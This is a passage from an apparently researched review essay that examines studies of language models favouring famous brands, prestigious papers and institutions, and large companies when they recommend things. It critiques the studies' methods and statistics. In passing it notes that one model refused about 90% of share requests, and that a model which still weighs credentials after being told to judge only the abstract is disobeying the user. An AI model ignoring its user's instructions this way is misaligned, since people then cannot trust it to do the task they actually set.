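
The size of the advantage needed to overturn the preference is therefore more informative. When the invented product was better on the specifications overall, the models still chose the real brand in only 3% of trials. When it had only a slightly higher rating, by about a tenth of a star, the results depended heavily on the model:

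| Model | How often the invented brand won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% |

The paper's main finding is that a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star breaks the monopoly. That figure is an estimate, averaged across these models, that falls between the two ratings tested. It does not hold for Claude, which chose the invented brand in only about 42.5% of trials even when that brand's rating advantage was much larger.

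It is not obvious which model is right. Individual ratings typically vary by about one star, so with 5,000 reviews each, the difference between two averages has a standard error of only about 0.02 stars. A gap of 0.1 is far too large to be luck, so if the reviews are trustworthy, a model should choose the higher-rated product. But sellers can buy fake reviews, and an unknown brand with thousands of reviews may deserve some suspicion. We can't tell whether Claude overweights the name without knowing how reliable such ratings are for unknown brands.

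Chu and Hou also varied quality more widely and found that rating, price and reviews together explained 82% of the variation in the models' rankings, while position in the list explained 6.5% and brand 1.2%. The brand figure depends on how much quality varied. Among products of medium quality, the real brand ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average and the invented ones 5.6, so the name can matter a lot when products are hard to tell apart.

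The choice of rivals limits what the experiment can show about fame. The researchers screened out any invented name the models seemed to know, so the test compares a known brand with an unknown one, and says little about Nike against Brooks. They argue that the models were not just penalising unfamiliar names, partly because some real brands were harder to beat than others. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, it won 67% of the time against Duracell batteries but only 43% against Anker cables. Duracell is surely at least as famous as Anker, though, so this difference doesn't look like an effect of fame either. Chu and Hou acknowledge that a brand's name carries everything the model has learned about it, and that they did not separate the frequency of the name from the rest. (Their summary of earlier research also reverses the result of Lichtenberg and colleagues, listing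 it as evidence that language models are more biased than collaborative filters.)

Advertising claims could also lead models to choose an unknown brand over a well-known one. When specifications were identical, an invented brand won 73% of the time if its description cited a made-up clinical trial or similar authority, but only 12% of the time if it claimed limited stock. In another test, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to about 20% when one of its nine rivals made such claims, but only to 94% when all nine made the same kind of claim.

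### Does web search help?

Many chatbots now search the web before they recommend something, and the pages they retrieve could introduce brands that were rare in the training text. Evidence suggests that models do respond to what they read when answering a question. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Retrieved text can therefore change which product a model recommends, but the new choice may be whichever product has the bigger advertising budget.

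Chu and Hou tested retrieval on a small scale. Their software ranked the ten skincare products by how closely each description matched the request, then gave the best matches to the model. The real brand's average rank was 8.5. When the models received only the top five products, the real brand was never among them, so the models never recommended it. When they received all ten and no rival made special claims, they recommended the real brand every time.

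Retrieval had removed the famous brand from the list but had not changed the models' preference for it. Commercial search engines are also unlikely to remove famous brands this way, because they rank pages by much more than similar wording, including signs of prominence such as links from other sites. The drugs that the models favoured in the *Nature Health* study were already prominent in Google results, so a model that looked them up would probably find the same brands.

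The model may also bias the search results through the queries it writes. If someone asks for a good moisturiser and the model searches for "CeraVe or La Roche-Posay", most of the results will be about those two brands. Chu and Hou's test couldn't detect this, because their software did the retrieval and the models wrote no queries. A direct test would record the models' queries, count the brands in them that the user hadn't mentioned, and compare the final answers with those based on a neutral query such as "moisturiser reviews".

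Researchers need to check that a model has actually searched. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with live web search to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in European cities. GPT-5.6 Sol gave no citations in 23% of its answers, and Żatuchin had to repeat an earlier batch of 600 requests because the interface had never run a search. Answers that named an individual cited that person's own website 2.6 percentage points more often than other answers did, and business directories 4.3 points more often. This suggests that the pages a model finds affect whom it names, though a model could also start with a name and then search for that person's website.

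Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, which measures how visible brands are to AI. Much of the research on this subject comes from firms with something to sell, so their results are better treated as leads. One of Żatuchin's earlier studies found almost no correlation (0.056) between brands' reputations and how often models recommended them, but it covered only twelve brands, so few that even a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go undetected. Another, with 66 brands, found that asking in a brand's own language instead of English helped local brands much more than global ones. If independent researchers confirmed that, users could get less famous suggestions by changing language. ARF's *What AI Recommends and Why*, from an advertising research body, describes answers about the "best" product as drawing on narrow, repetitive sets of familiar brands. Answers with so little variety could still recommend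 good products.

### How often should a model recommend the market leader?

All of these studies need some idea of how often an unbiased model would recommend a famous product, and they use different ones. The choice can decide the result. Take the five drug products from the earlier example, and suppose that the original brand has 10% of prescriptions and the highest price, and that all five work equally well:

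| Standard | How often to recommend the original brand |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of sellers | 20% |
| Market share | 10% |
| Medical quality | Any rate from 0% to 100% |
| Lowest price | Never |

A model that recommended the brand 15% of the time would be biased towards it if the standard is market share, and against it if the standard is equal treatment. By the price standard, those recommendations would be too expensive. The price standard is easy to defend for interchangeable medicines, at least for the person paying, but people reasonably disagree about how much extra quality is worth in headphones or skincare.

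Market share already reflects fame, and the user histories in the film studies have a milder version of this problem. Each history is specific to one person, but people can only watch films they have heard of, and earlier recommender systems may have influenced which films those were.

The records used to judge accuracy are also incomplete. A recommendation usually counts as right only if the records show that the user chose the item, so an excellent film that the user never came across counts as a mistake. This puts obscure items at a disadvantage. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) explores using a language model to fill in the missing judgments, but this can't help with items that are missing from the dataset. Goodbooks-10k, for example, contains only the 10,000 most popular books from a larger collection. A system tested on it can't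 recommend truly obscure books, so the test will miss most of any bias against them.

Żatuchin proposes measuring how much more often a model recommends someone than that person's public standing predicts. This is close to the right idea, because well-known people may be well known for good reason. But the proposed measure of standing includes press coverage along with review scores and professional registration. Press coverage partly measures fame, so adjusting for it would remove some of the bias the comparison is meant to find.

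## Do models rate famous scholars and institutions too highly?

A language model may favour a famous paper because it recalls the title easily, because the prompt shows the paper's citation count or journal, or because the paper is better. Researchers can separate these explanations more clearly for papers than for products, because an abstract fits in a prompt. They can keep the abstract the same and swap the credentials shown with it. If the swap consistently changes the model's choice, neither recall nor better content can be the reason.

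### Swapping the credentials

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) ran this test on computer science papers. They wrote 250 questions that a researcher might ask a search tool, such as which methods work best for summarising text. For each question, a model received ten papers and had to recommend one. Three papers were highly cited, three moderately cited, two little cited and two recent. Each entry gave the paper's title, abstract, journal or conference, and citation count, along with the authors' names, universities and h-indices. A scholar with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

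The models received three versions of each list, with the papers in the same order. One version had the true credentials, one swapped credentials between highly cited and little-cited papers, and one raised the credentials of moderately cited papers to elite levels. The table shows which papers eight models recommended, grouped by the papers' true standing.

| True standing | Share of the list | True credentials | Swapped | Boosted |
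|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Moderately cited | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| Little cited | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% | 12.0% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

Jinadu and colleagues emphasise that 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap. But they asked each version of a question only once, with the models' usual random sampling on. A model sampled this way can give different answers to the same prompt, and the study didn't measure how often that happens.

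The table gives a safer estimate. Random changes would leave each group's share about the same, but the highly cited papers' share fell by 19.6 percentage points when they lost their credentials, so the swap must have caused at least about half of the changes. After the swap, the little-cited papers received 20.2% of the recommendations, almost exactly their share of the list. A model that looked only at credentials would have favoured them strongly, so the content seems to have mattered too.

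Boosting had much less effect. It changed 21.7% of recommendations, but the moderately cited papers gained only two points. Many of these changes may be random. The published figures for this version also conflict. Boosted papers are listed as receiving 27.1% of recommendations, but all moderately cited papers together only 22.8%, even though the boosted papers were meant to come from that group.

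If random changes are about equally common in both versions, subtracting one rate from the other gives a cautious estimate of the swap's effect on each model:

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after boost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 |
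| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 |

The three commercial models relied less on credentials than most of the small open models did, but credentials still influenced their choices. The DeepSeek figures are doubtful because the researchers' software took the first number from 1 to 10 in each reply as the model's choice. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so that number may have come from the reasoning rather than the answer.

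These averages include prompts that told the model to ignore prestige. With the most emphatic instruction, changes after the swap fell from 44.2% to 31.4%, while mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell from 31.6% to 7.6%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that the instruction changes what models write more than what they choose. Changes after the boost stayed at about 21%. If most of those changes are random, the instruction removed about half of the swap's real effect, and its effects on explanations and choices differ less than they appear to.

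### Which credential matters most?

To compare the credentials, the researchers gave three of the small models lists of ten entries that had the same title and abstract and differed only in credentials. They then fitted a logistic regression to the models' choices. The table converts the coefficients into the effect of raising one credential by one standard deviation while the others stay the same.

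| Credential | Effect on the odds of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the venue | +24% |
| Median h-index of the authors | +18% |
| Highest h-index among the authors | +10% |
| Citation count | +10% |
| Prestige of the authors' institutions | −3% |

Venue affected the models' ratings most, and institution had almost no effect. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that venue matters because short names such as NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, often appear in text next to judgments of quality. The venues also ranged from elite conferences to preprints, which are posted without review, so part of the effect may be a preference for reviewed work.

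All five credentials together explained only a small part of the choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.033, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the average rate). Because the ten abstracts were identical, much of the rest was probably chance or position in the list. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the commercial models, which may rank the credentials differently.

### Changing the author's university

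A university's name does seem to matter when the model has no better credential to judge by. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as a journal editor and a reviewer. It judged ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS* under 40 invented author names, each placed at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The model had identified who really wrote six of the papers, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

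The editor scored the same manuscript 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored it 0.6% lower, when it came from a less prestigious university. The reviewer also recommended rejection in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%. The difference in the editor's scores remained statistically significant in all three broad fields after correcting for the number of tests, but the difference in rejections was only just significant before correction.

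The paper's abstract leads with a larger effect, which is that naming the author cut recommendations to reject by about a quarter, or 1.7 points. Most of that drop is not due to prestige. A less prestigious university raises the rate by only half a point, so its authors still did better than anonymous ones by more than a point. Having any author line seems to have helped. The comparison also includes only 500 reviews of anonymous papers, against 80,000 of papers with named authors.

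These effects are much smaller than the changes in paper recommendations, but the two results are compatible. When a model has to pick one of ten similar papers, a 1% difference in its ratings can decide which comes first. The *PNAS* papers had also passed review, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline submissions.

Two other experiments had similar results. In one, models reviewing more than 1,000 economics papers gave higher ratings to papers from elite institutions and prominent male authors than to the same papers without names. In the other, nine models reviewing machine-learning papers consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. Some biases were hard to see in the final ratings but appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating, so a small preference can disappear when a model has to give a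 whole number.

Human reviewers favour prestige too. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for papers from top-ranked institutions. Howell and colleagues didn't have people review their ten manuscripts, so they can't tell whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than a human reviewer's.

### References from memory

When a model supplies references itself, there are no displayed citation counts to sway it. Any tilt towards famous papers must therefore come from what it learned in training or from the quality of those papers, and these studies do not separate the two.

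*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each one removed from the opening parts of 166 machine-learning papers. The suggested papers that really existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained when the researchers compared papers from the same period, or with similar venues, numbers of authors and title lengths.

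Only 64% of GPT-4's suggestions existed, which complicates the comparison. A model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, so excluding invented references also excludes failed attempts to name obscure papers. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, partly addresses this. The researchers asked GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers across the sciences and humanities. If it produced eight real references for a paper, for example, they compared those with the eight most cited references in the paper's own list. GPT-4o's references were still cited more often.

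More than 60% of the real papers GPT-4o cited were among the most cited 1% for their field and year. Human authors also favour highly cited papers, but less strongly. Their share was less than half as large, though still far above the 1% that picking papers at random would give.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how models and authors cite, sentence by sentence. They removed about 64,000 sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing, then asked six models, including GPT-5.1, to replace each sentence with one citing the same number of works. Another model classified every citation as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

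For supporting citations, the models cited works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices. For contrasting citations, the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less-cited works than the authors did. The main difference in contrasting citations was age, with the models choosing works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the authors cited. The models also turned criticism into agreement. Where an author had written that language models fail at a certain kind of social reasoning, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper suggesting that they can do it.

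Human choices are biased too. Authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with at most 1.6% for any model, so some of the less famous works in human reference lists are there because of who wrote them. But this can't explain most of the gap in citation counts. Even if 10% of an author's references came from such connections and had only a tenth as many citations as the rest, they would lower the typical (geometric mean) count by only about a fifth.

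A better defence of the models is that they saw only the paper's title, the section heading and one sentence on either side of the gap, while the author knew the whole argument. With so little context, a well-known paper may be the safest suggestion, just as a popular film is for a user with a short viewing history. The models also couldn't cite work published after their training. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so the age of the models' choices probably explains some of the difference in citation counts. However, Liu and colleagues still found the age difference among works old enough for the models to know.

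A comparison in *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is weak evidence of bias in either direction, though it seems to contradict the other studies. The researchers asked models for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI and found that the suggestions were, on average, less cited than a list of "important" papers. But they built that list mainly by sorting papers by citations, so almost any other list would have fewer citations on average. They also counted suggestions with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed the obscure ones. The paper's own abstract reports the opposite result, that models tend to recommend more cited work.

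### Naming the experts

Asking a model for people instead of papers gives similar results. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models to name physicists, including leading experts in a field and influential scientists of a given period. The models mostly named real scientists, but favoured senior, highly cited and productive ones. A follow-up with 43 models by Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, found that the results depend partly on the prompt. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate but uniform lists, dominated by highly productive scholars.

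This is harder to call a bias, because someone who asks for the most influential physicists is asking about standing, and citations are a reasonable measure of that. Naming the same people would be more clearly a mistake if the user wanted a reviewer with a particular skill or a good supervisor. To detect that mistake, researchers would need to know who has the skill or supervises well, and publication databases don't record either.

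Recall clearly contributes to these lists. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 scholars, given only each scholar's name and field and no web search. The models recovered roughly twice as large a share of coauthors for highly cited scholars as for little-cited ones. Clinical medicine was an exception, with no significant difference. This reflects a gap in knowledge rather than a preference, but it can leave a little-known scholar out of a model's answer before merit is considered.

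### Does prestige count twice?

None of these experiments isolates the third explanation, that famous work is better. To do that, researchers would need experts to rate the papers without seeing who wrote them or where they appeared, and then check whether models favour famous papers over others that the experts rated equally. Jinadu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human judgments of which paper best answered each question.

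Without such ratings, using prestige is easier to defend than the word "bias" implies. An abstract doesn't show whether the experiments were sound or the data honest. Reviewers at a good conference have read the whole paper, so their decision to accept it is evidence about the parts the model can't see. Jinadu and colleagues count any change of recommendation as bias, because the user asked for the most relevant paper and only the credentials changed. But the user asked for the paper that "best addresses the query", and a reader with ten abstracts and no time to check them might sensibly prefer one that had passed a demanding review. This defence doesn't apply when the prompt says to judge only the abstract, and a model that still follows the credentials is then disobeying the user.

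The main objection is that prestige can count twice. Much of what makes a paper from a good laboratory better, such as a clear question and a careful method, is already visible in the text. A judge who gives credit for these and then adds more because of the laboratory's name has used the same evidence twice. In terms of odds, the correct calculation is

odds that the paper is good = prior odds × *L*(text) × *L*(prestige, given the text).

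Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is for a good paper than for a bad one. Suppose good and bad papers are equally common, and good papers are three times as likely as bad ones to come from a top university. Judging by its text alone, the odds that one paper is good are four to one. Among papers with equally convincing texts, good ones are only 1.2 times as likely as bad ones to come from a top university. The correct odds are then 4 × 1.2, or 4.8 to one, a probability of 83%. A judge who multiplies by three instead gets twelve to one, or 92%. If the university's prestige adds no information beyond the text, the last ratio is 1 and the university's name should make no difference.

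Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carries no information in their experiment, because the manuscripts are identical. The quality of the ten papers indeed didn't change with the name at the top. But the model was given one version at a time, with no way to tell that the name was invented. An author's university might still be evidence of something the manuscript leaves out, such as whether the laboratory had the equipment to do the work properly.

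Other evidence suggests more strongly that models give a university's name the wrong weight. Howell and colleagues also had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent post, far more often to those at the elite universities, although in reality tenure is more common at universities that do less research. A model with such a distorted picture of academic careers is unlikely to get that weight right.

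Credentials also overlap. Reviewers favour well-known institutions, publication in a good venue brings citations, and citations raise the h-index. Someone who treats institution, venue, citations and h-index as separate evidence may count one early advantage four times.

In peer review, prestige can be counted twice even if the model weighs it perfectly. An editor usually knows where the authors work. If the model's score already accounts for that and the editor then adjusts for it again, the decision gives prestige too much weight. The editor can avoid this by hiding the authors' details from the model, which is easier than hiding them from human reviewers, who often recognise well-known authors anyway.

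Comparing a model's ratings of abstracts and full papers could test whether it uses prestige only to fill gaps in information. If so, it should rely on credentials less when it has the full paper. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that full texts might reduce the effect, but they tested only abstracts.

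## Do models favour famous companies when they pick investments?

Fame is a weaker clue to an investment's future returns than to the quality of a product or paper. Investors already know that Apple is successful, and its share price reflects that. Someone who buys the shares today will do unusually well only if Apple turns out better than the price implies.

Stock picks also have a natural benchmark. An investor with no special knowledge can hold every company in proportion to its total market value, as an index fund does. Apple makes up a large part of that portfolio, so a model that often names Apple isn't necessarily biased.

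### Which shares do models name?

In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for investment plans. Each prompt gave up to five details: a budget of $10,000 to $50,000, how long the user wanted to invest, whether the user was risk-averse or risk-neutral, the state of the economy, and the type of investment the user preferred. Combining these details produced 16,200 prompts about shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios. The researchers gave each prompt to every model five times.

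The table shows how the models divided the money in the prompts about shares. The last row gives each company's rough weight in early 2025 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Model | Apple | Microsoft | Nvidia | Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 31.6% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26.3% | 13.7% | under 1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 26.9% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
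| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.0% | 14.3% | under 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.0% | 13.6% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 8.1% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0% | 16.5% | under 2.5% | 8.0% |
| S&P 500 | about 7% | about 6% | about 6% | under 1% |

Qwen-Plus put more than four times as much into Apple as an index fund would. But size alone doesn't explain the models' choices. Nvidia was worth about as much as Microsoft, yet six of the seven models gave it less than half its index weight, perhaps because much of their training text predates its recent rise in value. Most models gave Johnson & Johnson far more than its index weight. It is a well-known, steady company, which suits prompts that never described a user who liked risk. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it refused about 90% of the requests for shares.

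Comparing the models' choices with the prompts gives stronger evidence of bias than comparing them with the index. About nine in ten prompts asked for one of nine types of company, defined by size and by book-to-market ratio, which compares a company's value in its accounts with its value on the stock market. Apple fits only one of these types, large companies with a low ratio, so it suited about 20% of all prompts, including those that named no type. A model that chose Apple only when it suited the prompt could therefore have put at most about 20% of its money into the company. Qwen-Plus put in 31.6%, so more than a third of its Apple money must have come from prompts that asked for a different type of company. Microsoft suits the same prompts as Apple, so the 20% limit also applies to the two companies combined. Together they took between 28% and 50% of the money in five of the seven models.

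The paper's own measure of bias, the Gini index, is less informative. It is 0 when all products receive equal amounts and approaches 1 when a few receive almost everything. The models averaged 0.95 for shares. But the index covers only the products that a model mentioned. A model that always split the money equally between Apple and Microsoft would score 0, and if it also gave a few dollars to 98 small companies, it would score about 0.98. A market-weighted portfolio would also score high.

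### Balanced arguments for and against

The models in that study had to think of companies themselves, so how easily a company comes to mind could explain much of the result. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models the company's name and arguments for buying and selling its shares. It covered 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote equal numbers of buy and sell arguments for each company. Every buy argument predicted a 5% rise in the share price, and every sell argument predicted a 5% fall.

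Six models then had to choose whether to buy or sell, ten times per company, with the arguments in random order. The researchers ran the whole test three times. Their bias score is

π = (*B* − *S*) / (*B* + *S*),

where *B* and *S* are the numbers of decisions to buy and sell. The share of decisions to buy is therefore (1 + π)/2, which the table gives for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies.

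| Model | Bought, largest companies | Bought, smallest companies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.5% | 92.0% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.5% | 83.0% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0% | 64.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.0% | 58.5% | 11.5 |
| Mistral Small | 64.0% | 55.0% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 42.0% | 12.5 |

Every model preferred the largest companies. Lee and colleagues attribute this to popularity, since large companies appear more often in training text, but they measured company size, not how often each company was mentioned. Five of the six models also favoured technology over every other sector, and several of the largest companies are in technology, so the two preferences may partly be the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably knows more about the biggest companies, so it may also have written more persuasive arguments for buying them. But even the smallest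 companies in the test are fairly well known, and the gap might be wider for obscure ones.

An earlier study, *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2024), found a much weaker effect, with correlations below 0.1 between models' scores and companies' market value. The two studies could both be right if size makes a small difference on average and models' judgments of individual companies vary a lot for other reasons.

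Lee and colleagues also tested whether stronger opposing evidence would change the models' choices, using the groups of companies that each model favoured most. When the models were given only arguments against their preference, they almost always switched. When they were given three arguments against it and two in favour, they switched much less often, and the models with the strongest initial preferences tended to switch least.

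That may be reasonable. Three predictions of a 5% fall and two of a 5% rise average out at a fall of just 1%, which a mild expectation that shares usually go up could outweigh. The results of another test are harder to justify, because most models switched less than 60% of the time even when predictions of a 5% move in the direction they favoured were set against predictions of a 15% move the other way. But that test measured preferences between investment styles, such as buying shares that have recently fallen, not between large and small companies.

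### Hiding the company's name

Researchers can measure the effect of a company's name by having a model judge a text with the name and again without it. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, define a model's bias towards a company as the difference between its two scores for how positive the text is. Researchers can also use share prices to check which score was the better guide.

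Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether each of about 310,000 news headlines was good or bad news for the company's share price. They first replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah", and did the same with the names of its main products, since a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple. Their simulated strategy bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day.

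A company's name can affect how the model rates a headline in two ways. Suppose the headline only announces that Google will publish its results for the third quarter of 2019 tomorrow, which is neither good nor bad news. If the model learned in training that those results were poor, it may rate the headline as bad. This look-ahead bias makes a strategy look better on old news than it could have been in practice, since nobody trading at the time could have known the results. But the model may instead rate the headline as good because it learned that Google generally did well that year. Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect, and it can occur with new headlines too.

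The table shows the average daily return of the strategy, in hundredths of a percentage point. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Name shown | Name hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set of companies, to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| S&P 500 companies, to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Broad set of companies, after September 2021 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
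| S&P 500 companies, after September 2021 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, look-ahead bias should have helped the strategy that showed the model company names, but that strategy earned less than the one that hid them. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction hurt returns more than look-ahead bias helped them. After the cutoff, when the model had no outcomes to remember, the results for the two sets of headlines point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant at conventional levels.

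The claim that hiding names helps most with large companies rests mainly on comparing these two sets. The median company was worth $57 billion in one and $2.6 billion in the other, but the headlines also came from different sources.

GPT-3.5's verdicts in the paper were slightly more accurate with company names, even though the strategy earned more without them. For S&P 500 companies before the cutoff, its good and bad verdicts were right about 51% of the time with the name and 50% without it. After the cutoff, the figures were 54% and 50%. Like the returns, a regression that averaged the verdicts by company and trading period favoured hidden names. Whether hiding names helps therefore seems to depend on whether one measures accuracy on individual headlines or returns.

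GPT-3.5 gave verdicts on large companies more often than on smaller ones, but those verdicts were often negative, so the effect is also different from favouring famous companies. After the cutoff, the companies it picked to buy were worth $46 billion on average, those it picked to bet against $70 billion, and those it gave no verdict on $32 billion. Familiarity seems to have made the model more likely to give a verdict, though headlines about large companies may also contain more real news.

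### When the name is useful

A company's name can also help a model understand the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 people. The layoffs are bad news at a struggling retailer but may be good news at a profitable technology company that is cutting costs.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors and estimate the chance that each company's credit rating would be cut within a year. All the main transcripts dated from after the model's training cutoff. Estimates from the original text predicted actual cuts better than estimates from versions with names hidden, which added no significant predictive power when the two were combined. The original text also gave better predictions of share returns, including in a test on news headlines. The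 main result held for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

This is the strongest evidence against a general distraction effect, but Wu and colleagues removed more than the company's name. One of their methods also replaced numbers, places and other names, and the other had a model rewrite the text. When they kept only one kind of detail, numbers and the names of companies and people each restored more of the original estimate than places did. GPT-3.5 is also an older model, and newer ones may be better at using background knowledge about a company without it overriding the news.

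A third study found that hiding names changes little. Engelberg and colleagues have a model mask and rewrite an article repeatedly until another model can no longer tell which company it is about. According to a seminar abstract by William Mullins, one of the researchers, verdicts on the original and rewritten articles agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues object that it may also include useful information that the rewriting removed. The difference between the two versions is

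advantage of showing the name = remembered outcomes + useful context − distraction.

A result near zero could therefore mean that all three are small or that they cancel out. Using only text from after the training cutoff removes the first term but not the other two.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models can often identify a company from the rest of a text even when its name is hidden. But researchers hid both names and dates in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), and the best of ten models included the right company among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time.

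Look-ahead bias is stronger for famous companies. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) reports that models remember the price movements of well-known shares but do little better than chance on obscure ones. A test on old data can therefore make a model seem especially good at judging famous companies, an advantage that will disappear when it predicts the future. The paper distinguishes this memory from a "brand prior", such as a lasting belief that Nvidia is a strong company. Removing remembered outcomes would leave that belief in place.

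### Models from different countries

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found that a model can be more enthusiastic about companies that its training text rarely covers, so more mentions don't always lead to higher ratings. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed in China. Over the period they examined, Chinese financial media had published an average of 27 articles about each company, and American media fewer than two.

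GPT-4.1 predicted share prices 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek did, a difference of about 12.5% of the average price, and its errors were about 12% larger. It was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese, and tended to be more pessimistic than DeepSeek when the news reported mainly in Chinese was good. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave both models summaries of the Chinese articles. The models also agreed about American companies and about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names.

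The content of the missing articles therefore mattered more than the number of mentions. A company that is obscure to a model can benefit if most of the missing articles are unfavourable.

However, these are not clearly forecasts of returns. The prompts gave each company's name and ticker symbol, but apparently not its current share price. If a share had fallen from 25 yuan to 20, a model could predict 25 by repeating the old price from its training data, without forecasting a rise. The news summaries may have helped partly by showing how the companies were doing at the time. The study's earnings figures are also odd, because DeepSeek's average error works out at about 2.7 yuan per share when actual earnings averaged about 0.6. A few extreme cases probably dominate the result.

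### Wrong forecasts or a short list?

These studies show that models name a few famous companies too often, and in some cases ignore what the user asked for. They do not show that models overestimate those companies' returns. Zhi and colleagues asked models for recommendations but not forecasts, and Lee and colleagues made models choose between buying and selling but did not check how the shares then performed.

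Tests on live markets rule out look-ahead bias, but they must include obscure companies to show whether models favour famous ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily decisions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American companies from February to November 2026. When all three models judged the same share, they all recommended buying it about 96% to 97% of the time. In calm markets, these unanimous decisions were right 8.6 percentage points more often than the shares rose in general. However, the study included no small companies, and the models might have recommended those just as often.

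A model may also be too optimistic about a famous company because its shares have just gone up, rather than because of its name. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) tested a model using only a share's past monthly returns, with no name or dates. For each extra percentage point of return in the latest month, the model's forecast for the next month rose by about 0.4 points, far more than such returns usually justify.

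Checking forecasts against returns would take a very long time, because the returns of large and small companies often differ by ten percentage points in a year, in either direction. Suppose a model overestimates the returns of large companies by two points a year compared with small ones. After *T* years, the average difference would have a standard error of about 10/√*T* points, so it would take about 100 years for the bias to be twice the standard error. Forecasts of company earnings would be a more practical test, because earnings are easier to predict and researchers can compare models' errors with those of human analysts.

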